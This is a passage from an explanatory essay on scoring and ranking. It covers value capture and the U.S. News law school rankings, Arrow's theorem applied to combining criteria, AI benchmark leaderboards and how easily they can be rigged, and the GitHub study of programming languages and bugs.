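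The argument is also mainly about what scoring does to people, and gives less reason to think that a compulsory score is inaccurate. A compulsory driving test that nobody enjoys may still identify people who can't drive. For the hiring panel, Nguyen's point applies most directly to engineers already at the firm, whose performance it will score for years. His remedy is to give people local control over how others evaluate them. In one of his classes, the students now design the grading system together. He doesn't claim this would work everywhere. The games writer W. Eric Martin (2026) quotes him on whether people can stop playing somebody else's game: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

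### The ranking of American law schools

The best-documented case is the ranking of law schools. The magazine U.S. News & World Report first ranked them in 1987, using only a survey of deans, of whom 96 of 183 replied. In 1990 it began ranking them yearly with a formula that combined opinion surveys with measures of school performance. It soon ranked every accredited law school in the country, but only the top 25 or 50 schools in other professional fields.

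Sauder and Espeland (2007), in *Fear of Falling*, studied what followed. The two sociologists and their team held 140 interviews, averaging 45 minutes, with law school administrators, teachers and staff, and visited seven schools to see how the effects spread within them. They also briefly interviewed 17 admissions staff and 93 prospective students, read the schools' websites and advertising, and analysed admissions statistics. For comparison, they interviewed 30 business school administrators.

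Administrators said they moved money towards whatever the formula counted, even when they doubted it was well spent. They paid for marketing to raise their scores in the opinion surveys, and offered more merit scholarships, which attract students with high test scores and so improve the incoming class's statistics. Some schools also gamed the formula. If a formula counts only full-time students, for example, a school can raise its average test score by moving weaker applicants to a part-time course. In admissions and careers offices, managing the ranking became a larger part of the work, and other kinds of expertise counted for less. Deans spent time preparing explanations of their school's position, and a fall in rank demoralised people at the school.

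Most administrators disliked the ranking, but they responded to it because applicants did. Sauder and Espeland report that a school's rank affected how many people applied, how many of the strongest students applied, and how many admitted students enrolled. Sauder and Lancaster concluded in *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006) that the ranking helped create differences between schools by magnifying small and statistically random ones. A school might rise a few places by luck and attract stronger applicants the next year. Those applicants' test scores then feed into the formula, so the school comes to deserve its higher place by the ranking's own standard.

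The ranking came to define what it was supposed to report. It gave every law school an exact position relative to every other. An interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings* calls Yale's reputation as the best law school largely a creation of U.S. News, and thinks most people would previously have named Harvard. Applicants came to treat a school's rank as a sign of their own ability, according to the Russell Sage Foundation, which published Espeland and Sauder's later book, *Engines of Anxiety*. This looks like value capture, although a student who wants a job at a firm that hires by rank may only be responding to an incentive.

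Much of the study's evidence is what administrators said about a ranking that most of them resented, and a dean whose school has slipped has a reason to blame the formula. The study also couldn't compare ranked schools with unranked ones, because every accredited school was ranked. However, the figures on applicants and the comparison with business schools both support the administrators' account. Business schools reported similar pressures, but their deans said that having several rival rankings made small changes in rank matter less and left readers more sceptical.

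In 2022 the law school deans at Yale and Harvard stopped giving U.S. News some of the data it wanted, and more than 60 schools joined them. One complaint, according to *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts* in the ABA Journal, was that the ranking pressed schools to spend financial aid on high scorers instead of students in need. U.S. News then changed its method so that it no longer needed the schools' cooperation. Under the 2026 weights listed by Above the Law (2026), entrance tests and undergraduate grades together count for 9%, while employment and bar exam results count for 58%. Schools now have less to gain from using aid to attract high scorers, and more to gain from anything that raises their employment figures.

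Tiny differences still change the order at the top. Yale lost first place among law schools in April 2026, when Stanford held it alone for the first time. Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026) attributes the change partly to employment. Of Stanford's 199 graduates, 98.4% had found long-term work or gone on to further study, against 96.2% of Yale's 215. About three graduates at Stanford and eight at Yale had done neither, and a difference of five people would be an odd reason to choose a law school.

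### What defenders of scoring reply

Outsiders can't check unscored judgement. If experts can't fully explain their verdicts, a rejected applicant can't tell whether the experts saw a real weakness or preferred a friend. A scoring sheet at least leaves a record, so someone can check whether two applicants who gave the same answer got the same mark. Nguyen accepts much of this. He calls the demand for public data a powerful weapon against bias and corruption, and says that trusting local experts can let corruption in.

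This accountability defence gives a reason to accept the loss of context and tacit knowledge, but it doesn't show that either loss is small. When members of Congress worried about favouritism in grants from the National Endowment for the Arts, they imposed ticket sales as a measure. Any citizen could understand ticket sales and easily check them, but they had little to do with good art.

The defence is stronger against people who appeal to tacit knowledge to avoid any test. Polanyi's cyclist can't explain how to balance, but anyone can see that the bicycle stays up. A manager who claims a feel for talent should also be able to point to visible results, such as a record of good hires. Hoffman and colleagues looked for such a record among managers who overruled a hiring test, and on average they didn't find one.

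Numbers have also helped people find failures that experts denied. In Vienna in the 1840s, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis compared deaths from childbed fever in two clinics at the same hospital. About one mother in ten died in the clinic where doctors and medical students worked, compared with about one in 25 in the clinic run by midwives. Deaths fell sharply after Semmelweis made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, but many leading physicians still refused to believe that doctors had been spreading the disease.

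That case is a counterexample to the argument from tacit knowledge, since the experts were confident and wrong. It also shows that losing context does little harm when a measure, like deaths in the two clinics, means the same thing in each place and is very close to what everyone cares about. 99% Invisible reports Nguyen making the same point, that everyone counts deaths in the same way but there is no shared way to count mental health. How good an engineer is seems closer to mental health in this respect.

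Success of this kind may not last once people's careers depend on the count. In Nguyen's example about New York policing, officials introduced figures for arrests and closed cases, which at first exposed corruption and bias. Officers then learned to raise the figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes, or by writing speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once. Nguyen admits he learned the story from the television drama *The Wire*, so it illustrates the pattern but is not good evidence for it.

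A third reply is to use scores only as information and attach no rewards to them. This is meant to address Goodhart's and Campbell's laws, because people have little reason to distort a number that doesn't affect them. It doesn't address what the number left out in the first place. It's also hard to do, because readers can turn information into a reward by acting on it. U.S. News had no power to reward or punish a law school and presented its ranking as information for students, but applicants and employers acted on it. Derek Muller, a law professor who follows the rankings closely, defends them as a rough guide to which tier a school belongs in. If readers used them only in that way, schools would have less reason to compete over single places, but a publisher can't control how readers use a ranking.

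Someone who keeps a score private has more control. The educational technologist Stephen Downes points out that Nguyen's trade-off between portability and context applies to data combined from many people in many settings. Someone collecting data about one case in one setting can keep the context. The firm choosing an AI model could therefore test each one on 200 of its own customers' letters, have the staff who answer such letters judge the replies, and never show the letters to the developers. The results wouldn't have to make sense to anyone outside the firm, and no developer could train a model to do well on those letters. The staff would still struggle to say what makes a reply good, so the firm should ask them for an overall verdict on each reply as well as marks on a rubric.

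## Combining several criteria into one ranking

Suppose the firm runs its private test, the staff agree on every mark, and no developer has trained a model for the test. One AI model gets 90 out of 100 for accuracy and 40 for kindness, and another gets 60 and 62. The firm still has to combine the marks before it can name a winner, as the hiring panel does with its three scores for each finalist. It can choose from many rules for combining them, and different rules can produce different winners from the same marks.

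### Two small examples

The team choosing a programming language may not want to invent numbers for qualities like safety. It could instead rank the languages on each criterion, and prefer whichever of two languages is ahead on more criteria. Here is one plausible set of rankings for Rust, Python and C, an older language that is fast but makes memory errors easy:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
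|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | C | Rust | Python |
| Safety | Rust | Python | C |
| Ease of learning | Python | C | Rust |

C beats Rust on speed and ease of learning, Rust beats Python on speed and safety, and Python beats C on safety and ease of learning. Whichever language the team picks, another is ahead of it on two criteria out of three. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern among voters in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that each voter in such a case has a coherent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

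The firm has numbers, so it can take an average, but it has to decide which one. The arithmetic mean, half the sum of the two marks, is 65 for the accurate model and 61 for the even model. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 60 for the accurate model and about 61 for the even model. The accurate model has the higher arithmetic mean because it leads by 30 points on accuracy and trails by 22 on kindness. But the even model is 55% ahead on kindness and the accurate model is only 50% ahead on accuracy, so the even model has the higher geometric mean.

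The arithmetic mean makes sense only if a point of accuracy is worth a point of kindness. If the staff had marked kindness out of 200, the models would have 80 and 124 for it, and the even model would win on the arithmetic mean too (92 against 85), while the order by geometric mean would stay the same. The geometric mean makes sense only if a mark of zero means that a model has none of the quality being marked. If the testers added 20 points to all the original marks, perhaps by including easy questions that every model gets right, the arithmetic order would stay the same, but the accurate model would also win on the geometric mean (81.2 against 81.0).

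The choice of aggregation rule can change the rankings on real leaderboards. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) re-ranked 30 entries on GLUE, an early benchmark of language understanding. Ranking by arithmetic mean and by geometric mean placed the same seven entries at the top, but the two full rankings correlated at only .56. Changing the rule also raised human performance, which the leaderboard lists as an entry, by as many as 13 places.

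### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings avoids such trouble. The theorem he published in 1951 concerns voters, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, restate it with criteria in the voters' place. It involves six conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordinal information | The rule uses only the order of the options on each criterion, so relabelling the scores makes no difference if each order stays the same |
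| Weak ordering | The overall ranking is complete (of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C) |
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a ranking for every possible combination of scores |
| Weak Pareto | An option that is better than another on every criterion is better overall |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two options depends only on how those two do on each criterion, and not on any third option |
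| Non-dictatorship | No single criterion decides the overall order of two options whenever they differ on it |

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of criteria, no rule meets all six.

The proof is short for a rule that treats all three criteria alike and all options alike. Such a rule must always give the same result when one option leads another on two criteria and trails on the third. If the option that leads on two wins, the three languages form a cycle, and if the other option wins, the cycle runs backwards. The only other possibility is a tie, which fails on new test results where Rust beats Python on all three criteria, while C comes last on two of them and first on the third. C would then tie with both Rust and Python, so a transitive ranking would also have to tie Rust with Python, but Weak Pareto requires Rust to rank higher. Arrow's theorem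 adds that giving the criteria unequal influence doesn't help, unless one of them becomes a dictator.

If all six conditions applied to a word like "healthy", one person could be healthier than another in some respect, such as heart or joint health, but never overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible, because people compare each other's health without difficulty. They conclude that at least one condition must fail for most such words.

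### Ways out of the theorem

D'Ambrosio and Hedden regard Weak Pareto as almost incontestable, and think few comparisons have a dictator. The unrestricted domain condition is easier to question. A rule for comparing intelligence, for example, might not need to cover people with very high verbal intelligence and very poor spatial reasoning, because the two hardly ever go together. Several weaker versions of the condition still lead to the same impossibility, so D'Ambrosio and Hedden try to avoid the impossibility by changing the other assumptions, about the form of the ranking and the information that goes into it.

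Someone could give up transitivity and accept the cycles that majority rule can produce. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with ordinal information, majority rule is the only rule that covers every case, treats all options alike, treats all criteria alike, and lets a change on one criterion break a tie. A few philosophers, including Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, think that "better than" really can form cycles, but most disagree. May's proof also assumes that all criteria count equally. That assumption suits voters better than criteria, because counting one citizen's vote twice would be unfair, while giving ease of learning less weight than safety is unfair to no one.

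Giving up completeness leads to dominance, a rule that counts one option as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every criterion. John Weymark proved that dominance, too, is the only rule that meets a natural list of conditions, but his list also requires treating all criteria alike. Among the four original finalists, dominance ranks three of the six pairs: Carla above Ewa, and both Carla and Dev above Finn. The panel learns that neither Ewa nor Finn is the best candidate, but it can't choose between Carla and Dev, because Dev did better in the interview and worse on at least one other criterion.

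Dominance can rank fewer pairs of options as the number of criteria grows. If the criteria were unrelated and there were no ties, the chance that one of two options led on all *k* of them would be 1 in 2^(*k* − 1), or one in four with three criteria and one in 512 with ten. Real criteria tend to rise and fall together, so dominance is more common than this. D'Ambrosio and Hedden still think it leaves far too many pairs unranked to explain how people use words like "healthier".

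They find it more promising to allow richer information than the order of the options. If each criterion has an interval scale, and a gap on one criterion can be compared with a gap on another, the rule can be a weighted sum:

*c*₁*V*₁ + *c*₂*V*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*V*ₙ

Here *V*₁ is an option's score on the first criterion and *c*₁ is that criterion's weight. Amartya Sen showed that sums of this kind can meet all of Arrow's other conditions. If the criteria have ratio scales and amounts cannot be compared across them, the rule can be a weighted product, in which each score is raised to the power of its weight. With equal weights, this gives the same order as the geometric mean. When no score is negative, the weighted product is the only form of rule for such criteria that gives a complete and transitive ranking, respects Weak Pareto and avoids sudden jumps.

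Neither formula determines what the weights should be. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that many comparisons are vague, because several sets of weights are acceptable and they rank some pairs differently. This is one explanation for why the panel can't rank Dev and Gita. The panel can therefore escape Arrow's theorem and still disagree about how much coding should count.

Arrow allowed only ordinal information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. That reason is weaker for criteria. A team comparing languages has to decide how much speed it would give up for a language that is easier to learn, which doesn't require adding up different people's feelings. Teams make such decisions all the time.

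### Criteria on different kinds of scale

Sums and products don't apply directly when the language team can measure hosting costs but only rank readability. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses two shortcuts. The team could rank the costs too, but then a saving of €10 would count the same as a saving of €10,000. Or it could turn the readability ranking into numbers, for instance by giving each language a point for every language it beats, but those numbers would depend on which other languages were on the list.

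A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya suggests that no rule would do better. It applies when the criteria fall into two or more groups, each with its own ordinal, interval or ratio scale, and nobody can compare amounts in one group with amounts in another. The theorem concerns rules that give complete and transitive rankings. It keeps three of Arrow's conditions (unrestricted domain, Weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives) and adds four:

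- Pareto Indifference: options with the same scores on every criterion are equally good overall.
- Continuity: if one option is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change in their scores.
- Informational invariance: the ranking survives any relabelling that the scales permit, such as a change of currency for cost or new labels in the same order for readability.
- Subgroup non-dictatorship: no one group of criteria fixes the whole ranking while the rest count for nothing, even as tie-breakers.

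No rule meets all seven. If the team accepted the other six, it would have to choose by cost alone or by readability alone.

Without continuity, the team could rank the languages by cost and use readability to break ties. But then a language that was one cent a month cheaper would win however unreadable it was. Hedden and Nebel consider such strict priorities extreme for most purposes. They also describe subtler rules in which no group has permanent priority, but find that these have strange consequences too. They don't think the team can simply compare amounts across the groups either, since it seems nonsensical to them to ask whether a person has more knowledge than pleasure. A team may still choose a rate at which to trade cost for readability, but it would be deciding what it wants rather than discovering that two amounts are equal.

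Hedden and Nebel prefer to reject informational invariance. They imagine two observers who measure the same boxes, and one writes down numbers twice as large as the other's. That observer may have measured in half-inches while the other used inches, or may think the boxes are twice as long, wide and tall. Nobody can tell which from the numbers alone. A ranking shouldn't depend on the choice between inches and half-inches, but it may reasonably depend on how big the boxes are. Informational invariance rules out both kinds of dependence. Hedden and Nebel therefore apply the rule to real amounts, such as 5 kilograms, rather than the bare number 5.

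The language team could give points for readability and deduct one point for every €1,000 of monthly hosting cost. If it converted the bills into dollars, it would convert the €1,000 as well, and the deductions would stay the same. But if every bill doubled, cost would count for more against readability and the ranking might change. The invariance condition rules out such a change, although it seems sensible.

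This removes a proof that every rule must fail, but Hedden and Nebel don't recommend a particular rule. They suspect that different comparisons need different ones. When a criterion's levels have only an order, their sample rule also starts by assigning them numbers, which Rast objected to for looks and readability.

### Whether more of a good thing can be worse

Under all these rules, an option that is better on one criterion and at least as good on the rest is better overall. Philosophers call this principle Strong Pareto, and it is what makes dominance safe to use. Chang has disputed it, arguing that a life with more pleasure than another, and the same amount of everything else, might be worse because it is unbalanced. Similarly, a murder-mystery epilogue might add some literary merit to *Pride and Prejudice* but spoil the novel. Chang also thinks a philosopher could have too much of a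 particular kind of talent.

Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, defend the principle by questioning what counts as a criterion. Suppose one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 and 50. If balance between the two matters, it should be a third criterion. Hedden and Muñoz score it, for illustration, as −2 times the gap between the other two. The lives then score (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100), so the second is no longer at least as good in every respect. Balance can also matter without being a criterion, if each extra point adds less than the one before. For instance, adding the square roots of the scores ranks (49, 49) above (100, 0), by 14 to 10, but a higher score on either criterion still raises the total.

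Hedden and Muñoz treat "too much" of a good thing in a similar way. A latte needs a certain ratio of milk to coffee, so the criterion is closeness to that ratio, not the amount of milk. They also answer the doubt that adding two mildly insightful lines to a novel makes it any better overall. They argue that the novel is slightly better if the lines make it slightly more insightful and no worse in any other way.

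They use "dimension of value" to mean a distinct respect in which things can be good or bad and that affects overall value. This makes Strong Pareto almost true by definition, since one can answer any counterexample by adding a criterion. That is acceptable in a rule for thinking about value, but the rule is less reliable for people who use benchmarks, because benchmarks record whatever testers can measure. Longer replies to customers may be better up to a point and then worse, so a model that scores higher for length and the same for accuracy may not be the better model. Before relying on dominance, the firm has to check that more of each measured quantity is always better.

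The words "at least as good" also matter. Hedden and Muñoz show that a weaker requirement, that an option be better in one respect and not worse in any other, leads to cycles if some things are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. In a version of their example, three plans give three people different careers. Neither philosophy nor journalism is a better life for any of them. A plus sign marks a slightly improved version of a career.

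| Person | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Journalism | Philosophy+ | Philosophy |
| 2 | Philosophy | Journalism | Philosophy+ |
| 3 | Philosophy+ | Philosophy | Journalism |

Plan A is better than plan B for person 3 and not worse for anyone else. In the same way, B is better than C for person 1, and C is better than A for person 2. These comparisons form a cycle, so they can't rank the plans. The cycle is possible because "not worse" includes cases where two plans can't be compared. A hiring panel that can't compare two candidates on teamwork should therefore not treat them as equal on teamwork and let the coding score decide.

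### AI leaderboards as elections

Researchers have applied the same theory to leaderboards for AI models, treating tasks or criteria as voters and models as candidates. A common rule is the mean win rate, which is how often a model outranks its rivals across all the tasks. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with three models and nine tasks. The models rank in the order A, B, C on four tasks, B, C, A on three, and C, A, B on two. A and B each win 10 of their 18 comparisons, so they tie. Then a fourth model, D, is added, which does worse than B on all nine tasks but worse than A on only six. B now has 19 wins and A has 16, although the order of A and B hasn't changed on any task.

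Zhang and Hardt measured how much this happens on 18 real benchmarks. For the eleven that used win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the weaker models whose addition would change the order most. On more than half of these benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the length of the shortened table or more. For the seven that used average scores, they calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' scores on the task closer together without changing their order, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight.

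Zhang and Hardt found that rankings were less stable where tasks disagreed more about the models. Disagreement and instability correlated at .96 or .77 on benchmarks that used averages, depending on how they measured changes in the ranking. On benchmarks that used win rates, the correlations were .61 and .50. Weights matter little when the tasks largely agree, as Dawes's work on equal weights would suggest, but one task could then almost replace the whole benchmark.

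These results describe the worst case, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes and allowed a task to lose 99% or more of its weight. When no task could lose more than 90%, some model could still move by 18% to 71% of the table, depending on the benchmark.

More recent work asks how often the trouble arises in practice. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined 23 language models, now several generations old, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The results came from HELM, a project that evaluates models on several criteria. On formal logic, three of the models form the same kind of cycle as the programming languages:

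| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and shorter answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so the three form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues searched through the models and criteria and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Ranking the models by their average position avoids cycles but makes the order depend on which other models are included. On world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already there, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

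Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may never produce the combinations that cause problems. Gordienko and colleagues tested for three patterns that guarantee a proper majority ranking. The first two guarantee it only when the number of criteria is odd. In a single-peaked pattern, the models can be arranged in a line so that, on each criterion, one position ranks highest and models rank lower the further they are from it on either side. In a group-separable pattern, any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each criterion ranks one of the groups entirely above the other. In the strictest pattern, any two criteria order at most one pair of models differently.

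The researchers took 83 selections of models and 42 selections of criteria, and checked every combination on every subject. Majority rule gave a transitive ranking in 94% of the 198,702 cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. In 47% of the combinations, at least one of the three patterns held for all 57 subjects. The results depended heavily on the criteria, as these figures for sets of three show:

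| Criteria | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Transitive majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82% | 88% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 40% | 54% | 81% |

The accuracy criteria were different checks of whether the model's answer was correct, so they almost always agreed. Majority rule is therefore most reliable when the criteria already agree. With one accuracy criterion and two efficiency criteria, it still produced a proper ranking about four times in five. Most of the selections contained only three to five models, and the patterns were rarer in larger selections.

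### How many tasks it takes to change the winner

A developer can also change a ranking on purpose, by training a model on a benchmark's own questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the fewest tasks whose questions a developer would have to train on to put a given model first.

The calculation is easy for the arithmetic mean. The developer starts with the tasks where the model has the most room to improve and adds more until the total gain covers the gap in average score multiplied by the number of tasks. A model that trails the leader by an average of 5 points over 24 tasks needs 120 extra points. Gaining 40 points on each of its three worst tasks would be enough. Under the mean win rate, the model has to overtake each of its rivals on enough tasks, so a few large gains don't help as much.

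Gordienko and colleagues repeated the calculation for all 22 models on MMLU and all 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

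The median model is far from first place, and developers with a strong model have more reason to cheat. On MMLU, if the arithmetic mean decided the ranking, 14% of the models (three) could be first after training on five subjects or fewer, compared with 5% (one) under the mean win rate. Both figures include the existing leader, which needs no extra training, so two other models could have taken the lead under the mean and none under the win rate.

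The study makes cheating easier than it usually is by assuming that a model gets full marks on every task it has trained on and gets no worse at the others. This should affect the exact numbers more than the broad difference between the rules. But the win rate is also the rule under which adding a new model can reorder the models already in the table. HELM originally used the win rate but switched to average scores for its 2025 leaderboard, partly for that reason. A leaderboard's builders must therefore decide whether they worry more about cheating or about irrelevant newcomers.

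### Partial rankings, published weights and weights set by users

If no rule is right for everyone, a benchmark could publish a partial ranking. Dominance alone leaves too many pairs unranked, but the hiring panel could also rank one candidate above another whenever every reasonable set of weights does so. Suppose the members agree that coding should get between a quarter and a half of the total weight, with the rest split equally. All weights in that range put the original finalists in the order Carla, Dev, Ewa, Finn, so the panel can rank all four without settling on exact weights. Dev and Gita would remain unranked relative to each other, because their order changes when coding gets about 44% of the weight. The panel still has to agree on the range, but that is easier than agreeing on a single number.

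Gordienko and colleagues suggest something similar when majority rule produces a cycle. If no model beats all the others, the benchmark can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Majority rule gave a full ranking on 40 of them, and on another 21 a single model beat all the rest. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of models. A firm can then choose from the shortlist using the criteria that matter most to it.

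If a benchmark must produce a single ranking, its designers can at least publish the weights. Readers can then see, for example, that six of ten tasks test mathematics. Rofin and colleagues describe a correction for such imbalances that gives each group of related tasks the same total weight, however many tasks it contains. This stops anyone from doubling a subject's weight by splitting its test in two, but someone must still decide which tasks belong together. Developers can also learn from published weights where extra training would raise their scores most, as the law schools did from their ranking.

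Letting users set the weights makes it harder for developers to optimise for a single formula, but it works best for users who know how much of one criterion they would give up for another. Even a firm that would accept two more errors per hundred letters in exchange for replies that customers find clearly kinder might not know whether kindness deserves 30% or 45% of the weight. Users can also adjust the weights until their favourite comes first.

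Most such tools rank options by a weighted sum, but some good options can't come first under any weights. Suppose three models score (90, 40), (40, 90) and (62, 62) for accuracy and kindness. The third always gets 62, however the user divides the weight, while the better of the other two always gets at least 65. On the geometric mean with equal weights, the third model wins by 62 to 60. A firm that wants a model with no serious weakness can't bring the third one to the top by changing the weights, so it needs to see the separate scores or be able to set a minimum for each.

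## What studies of programming languages have measured

A team choosing a language for a payments service may also prefer separate scores to a weighted total. It then needs a score it can trust for each quality it cares about. Researchers have measured at least seven:

| Quality | Usual measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Running speed | Time to finish a set of small programs | Some of the programs are better written than others |
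| Energy use | Electricity the computer uses while they run | The programs keep different amounts of the processor busy |
| Defects | Bug fixes in public projects | The projects differ in much more than language |
| Time to finish a task | Hours that programmers take | Programmers differ greatly in speed |
| Ease of learning | Beginners' errors in short exercises | The exercises are unlike professional work |
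| Popularity | Search results or numbers of users | People often choose a language because others use it |
| Liking | Surveys of developers | People mostly know the languages they chose |

Defects have caused the fiercest dispute, partly because the data looked so plentiful.

### Languages and bugs on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and record each change as a "commit" with a short message. In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014) used these records to study whether some languages are associated with more bugs than others. They took the 50 most-starred projects in each of 17 languages and dropped those with very few commits, leaving 729 projects and about 1.58 million commits. They counted a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "error", "bug", "fix" or "issue", which gave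 566,000 bug fixes.

Busy projects have more bug fixes in any language, so the researchers fitted a model that allowed for this:

log(expected bug fixes) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ log(commits) + *b*₂ log(age) + *b*₃ log(size) + *b*₄ log(developers) + language effect

The language effect compares each language with the average. For C++ it was 0.23, so a project expected to have 100 bug fixes in an average language would be expected to have about 126 in C++ (100 × *e*^0.23). For Haskell the effect was −0.23, which gives about 79. Six languages had statistically significantly more bug fixes than average (C, C++, JavaScript, Objective-C, PHP and Python) and five had significantly fewer (Clojure, Haskell, Ruby, Scala and TypeScript). A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large.

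Ray and colleagues also grouped the languages by design. Functional languages, in which programmers build programs mainly from functions like those in mathematics, had fewer bug fixes than other kinds. Among functional languages, those with static typing had slightly fewer than the rest. In a statically typed language, a tool checks the program before it runs for errors such as multiplying a name by a date. Many programmers already believed that both features prevent bugs, and the study became famous.

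The paper described the effects as small and warned that they might be due to the kind of people who like functional languages. Language accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the model. That figure understates the effect, because the number of commits accounted for about 96%, and projects with more commits naturally have more bug fixes. Language accounted for about 16% of the remaining variation, more than project age, size and number of developers combined, so the association was large enough to be worth checking.

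### Checking the data

Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, obtained the data and part of the original code. Before examining the data itself, they repeated the analysis unchanged and found significant associations for ten of the eleven languages.

The earliest commit labelled as TypeScript dated from 2003, years before the language was invented. TypeScript files have names ending in ".ts", but so do some files that hold translations of a program's menus into other human languages. The original paper lists the digital currency bitcoin as the top TypeScript project. Only 16 of the 41 projects labelled as TypeScript contained any, and the three largest of those 16 held only descriptions of other code, so Berger and colleagues removed the language from their analysis.

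The same bug could also count several times, because 18 of the projects were related to Bitcoin, whose code people often copy to start new currencies. Duplicates made up less than 2% of all commits, but about 9% of those in C++. The data included V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's browser. V8's code is mostly C++, but nearly all of its commits in the data were to JavaScript files that test it. When a programmer fixed a C++ bug and added a test, the bug counted against JavaScript.

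The bug labels were worse. Berger and colleagues asked ten professional developers to examine 400 commits, and three developers judged each commit. By majority vote, 36% of the commits labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes, and 11% of the others were bug fixes that the keyword search had missed. One commit labelled as a fix changed tabs to spaces. Another concerned "infix operators", a syntax term that contains "fix".

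Testing many languages at once also created a statistical problem. If a researcher tests 16 languages that make no difference, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Berger and colleagues therefore set a much stricter threshold for each language. To allow for the wrong labels, they also created 100,000 artificial versions of the data by adding and removing bug labels at the error rates the developers had found. They then fitted the model to each version.

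Four associations remained. The table shows some of the estimates as the number of bug fixes expected in a project that would have 100 if it were written in an average language.

| Language | Ray and colleagues | Berger and colleagues | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 126 | 117 | Yes |
| C | 116 | 108 | No |
| Python | 111 | 106 | No |
| Ruby | 86 | 92 | Yes |
| Haskell | 79 | 89 | Yes |
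| Scala | 76 | 88 | No |
| Clojure | 75 | 86 | Yes |

Every estimate moved towards the average. (Scala's is further from 100 than Ruby's, but less certain.) The four languages whose results held up have no obvious feature in common that would explain them. Haskell has static typing and Clojure doesn't, and Ruby isn't a functional language. Even for C++ and Clojure, the two extremes, the model's predicted ranges of bug fixes for a single future project overlap substantially.

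### The argument over what survived

*Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* (Ray, Devanbu and Filkov, 2019) argues that the new analysis largely confirmed the original work. The three had already fixed the TypeScript error in a 2017 version of their paper, which reported statistically significant results for nine languages. Seven of the nine results remained significant when they applied a milder statistical correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings rather than the chance of any false alarm.

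The two sides disagree partly because they use different significance thresholds. After the milder correction, the p-values for C and Objective-C are .017 and .013, which are below the usual threshold of .05 but above the .01 that Berger and colleagues had chosen. The choice of threshold doesn't change the size of the estimates, so it doesn't matter to a reader who wants to know how many bugs to expect.

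The argument about labels was more substantial. Ray and colleagues examined 12 of the commits that the developers had rejected as bug fixes, and thought 10 of them were real ones. Berger, Maj and colleagues published all 71 rejected commits, out of 197 that the developers had checked, in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019), and disagreed with the developers about only six. Counting those six as bug fixes would lower the error rate from 36% to 33%, which is still far too high for a study looking for small differences.

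Both sides accept that the effects are small and that there may be none. But among papers that discussed the original results, Berger and colleagues counted 26 that said or implied that languages cause bugs and 4 that described the results as associations. The 2017 version had encouraged the causal reading with phrases such as "functional languages are better than procedural languages".

### Programmers, projects and age

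Clean data would not have settled the question, because languages differ in who uses them and for what. Berger and colleagues found that the share of commits that fix bugs generally falls as a project gets older. C has many mature projects, such as Linux, which may make it look less prone to bugs than it is. About 10% of the developers wrote half of the commits, and some worked on several projects, so a few careful people could improve a language's record. An operating system may also be harder to get right than a browser game, and its developers have fewer languages to choose from.

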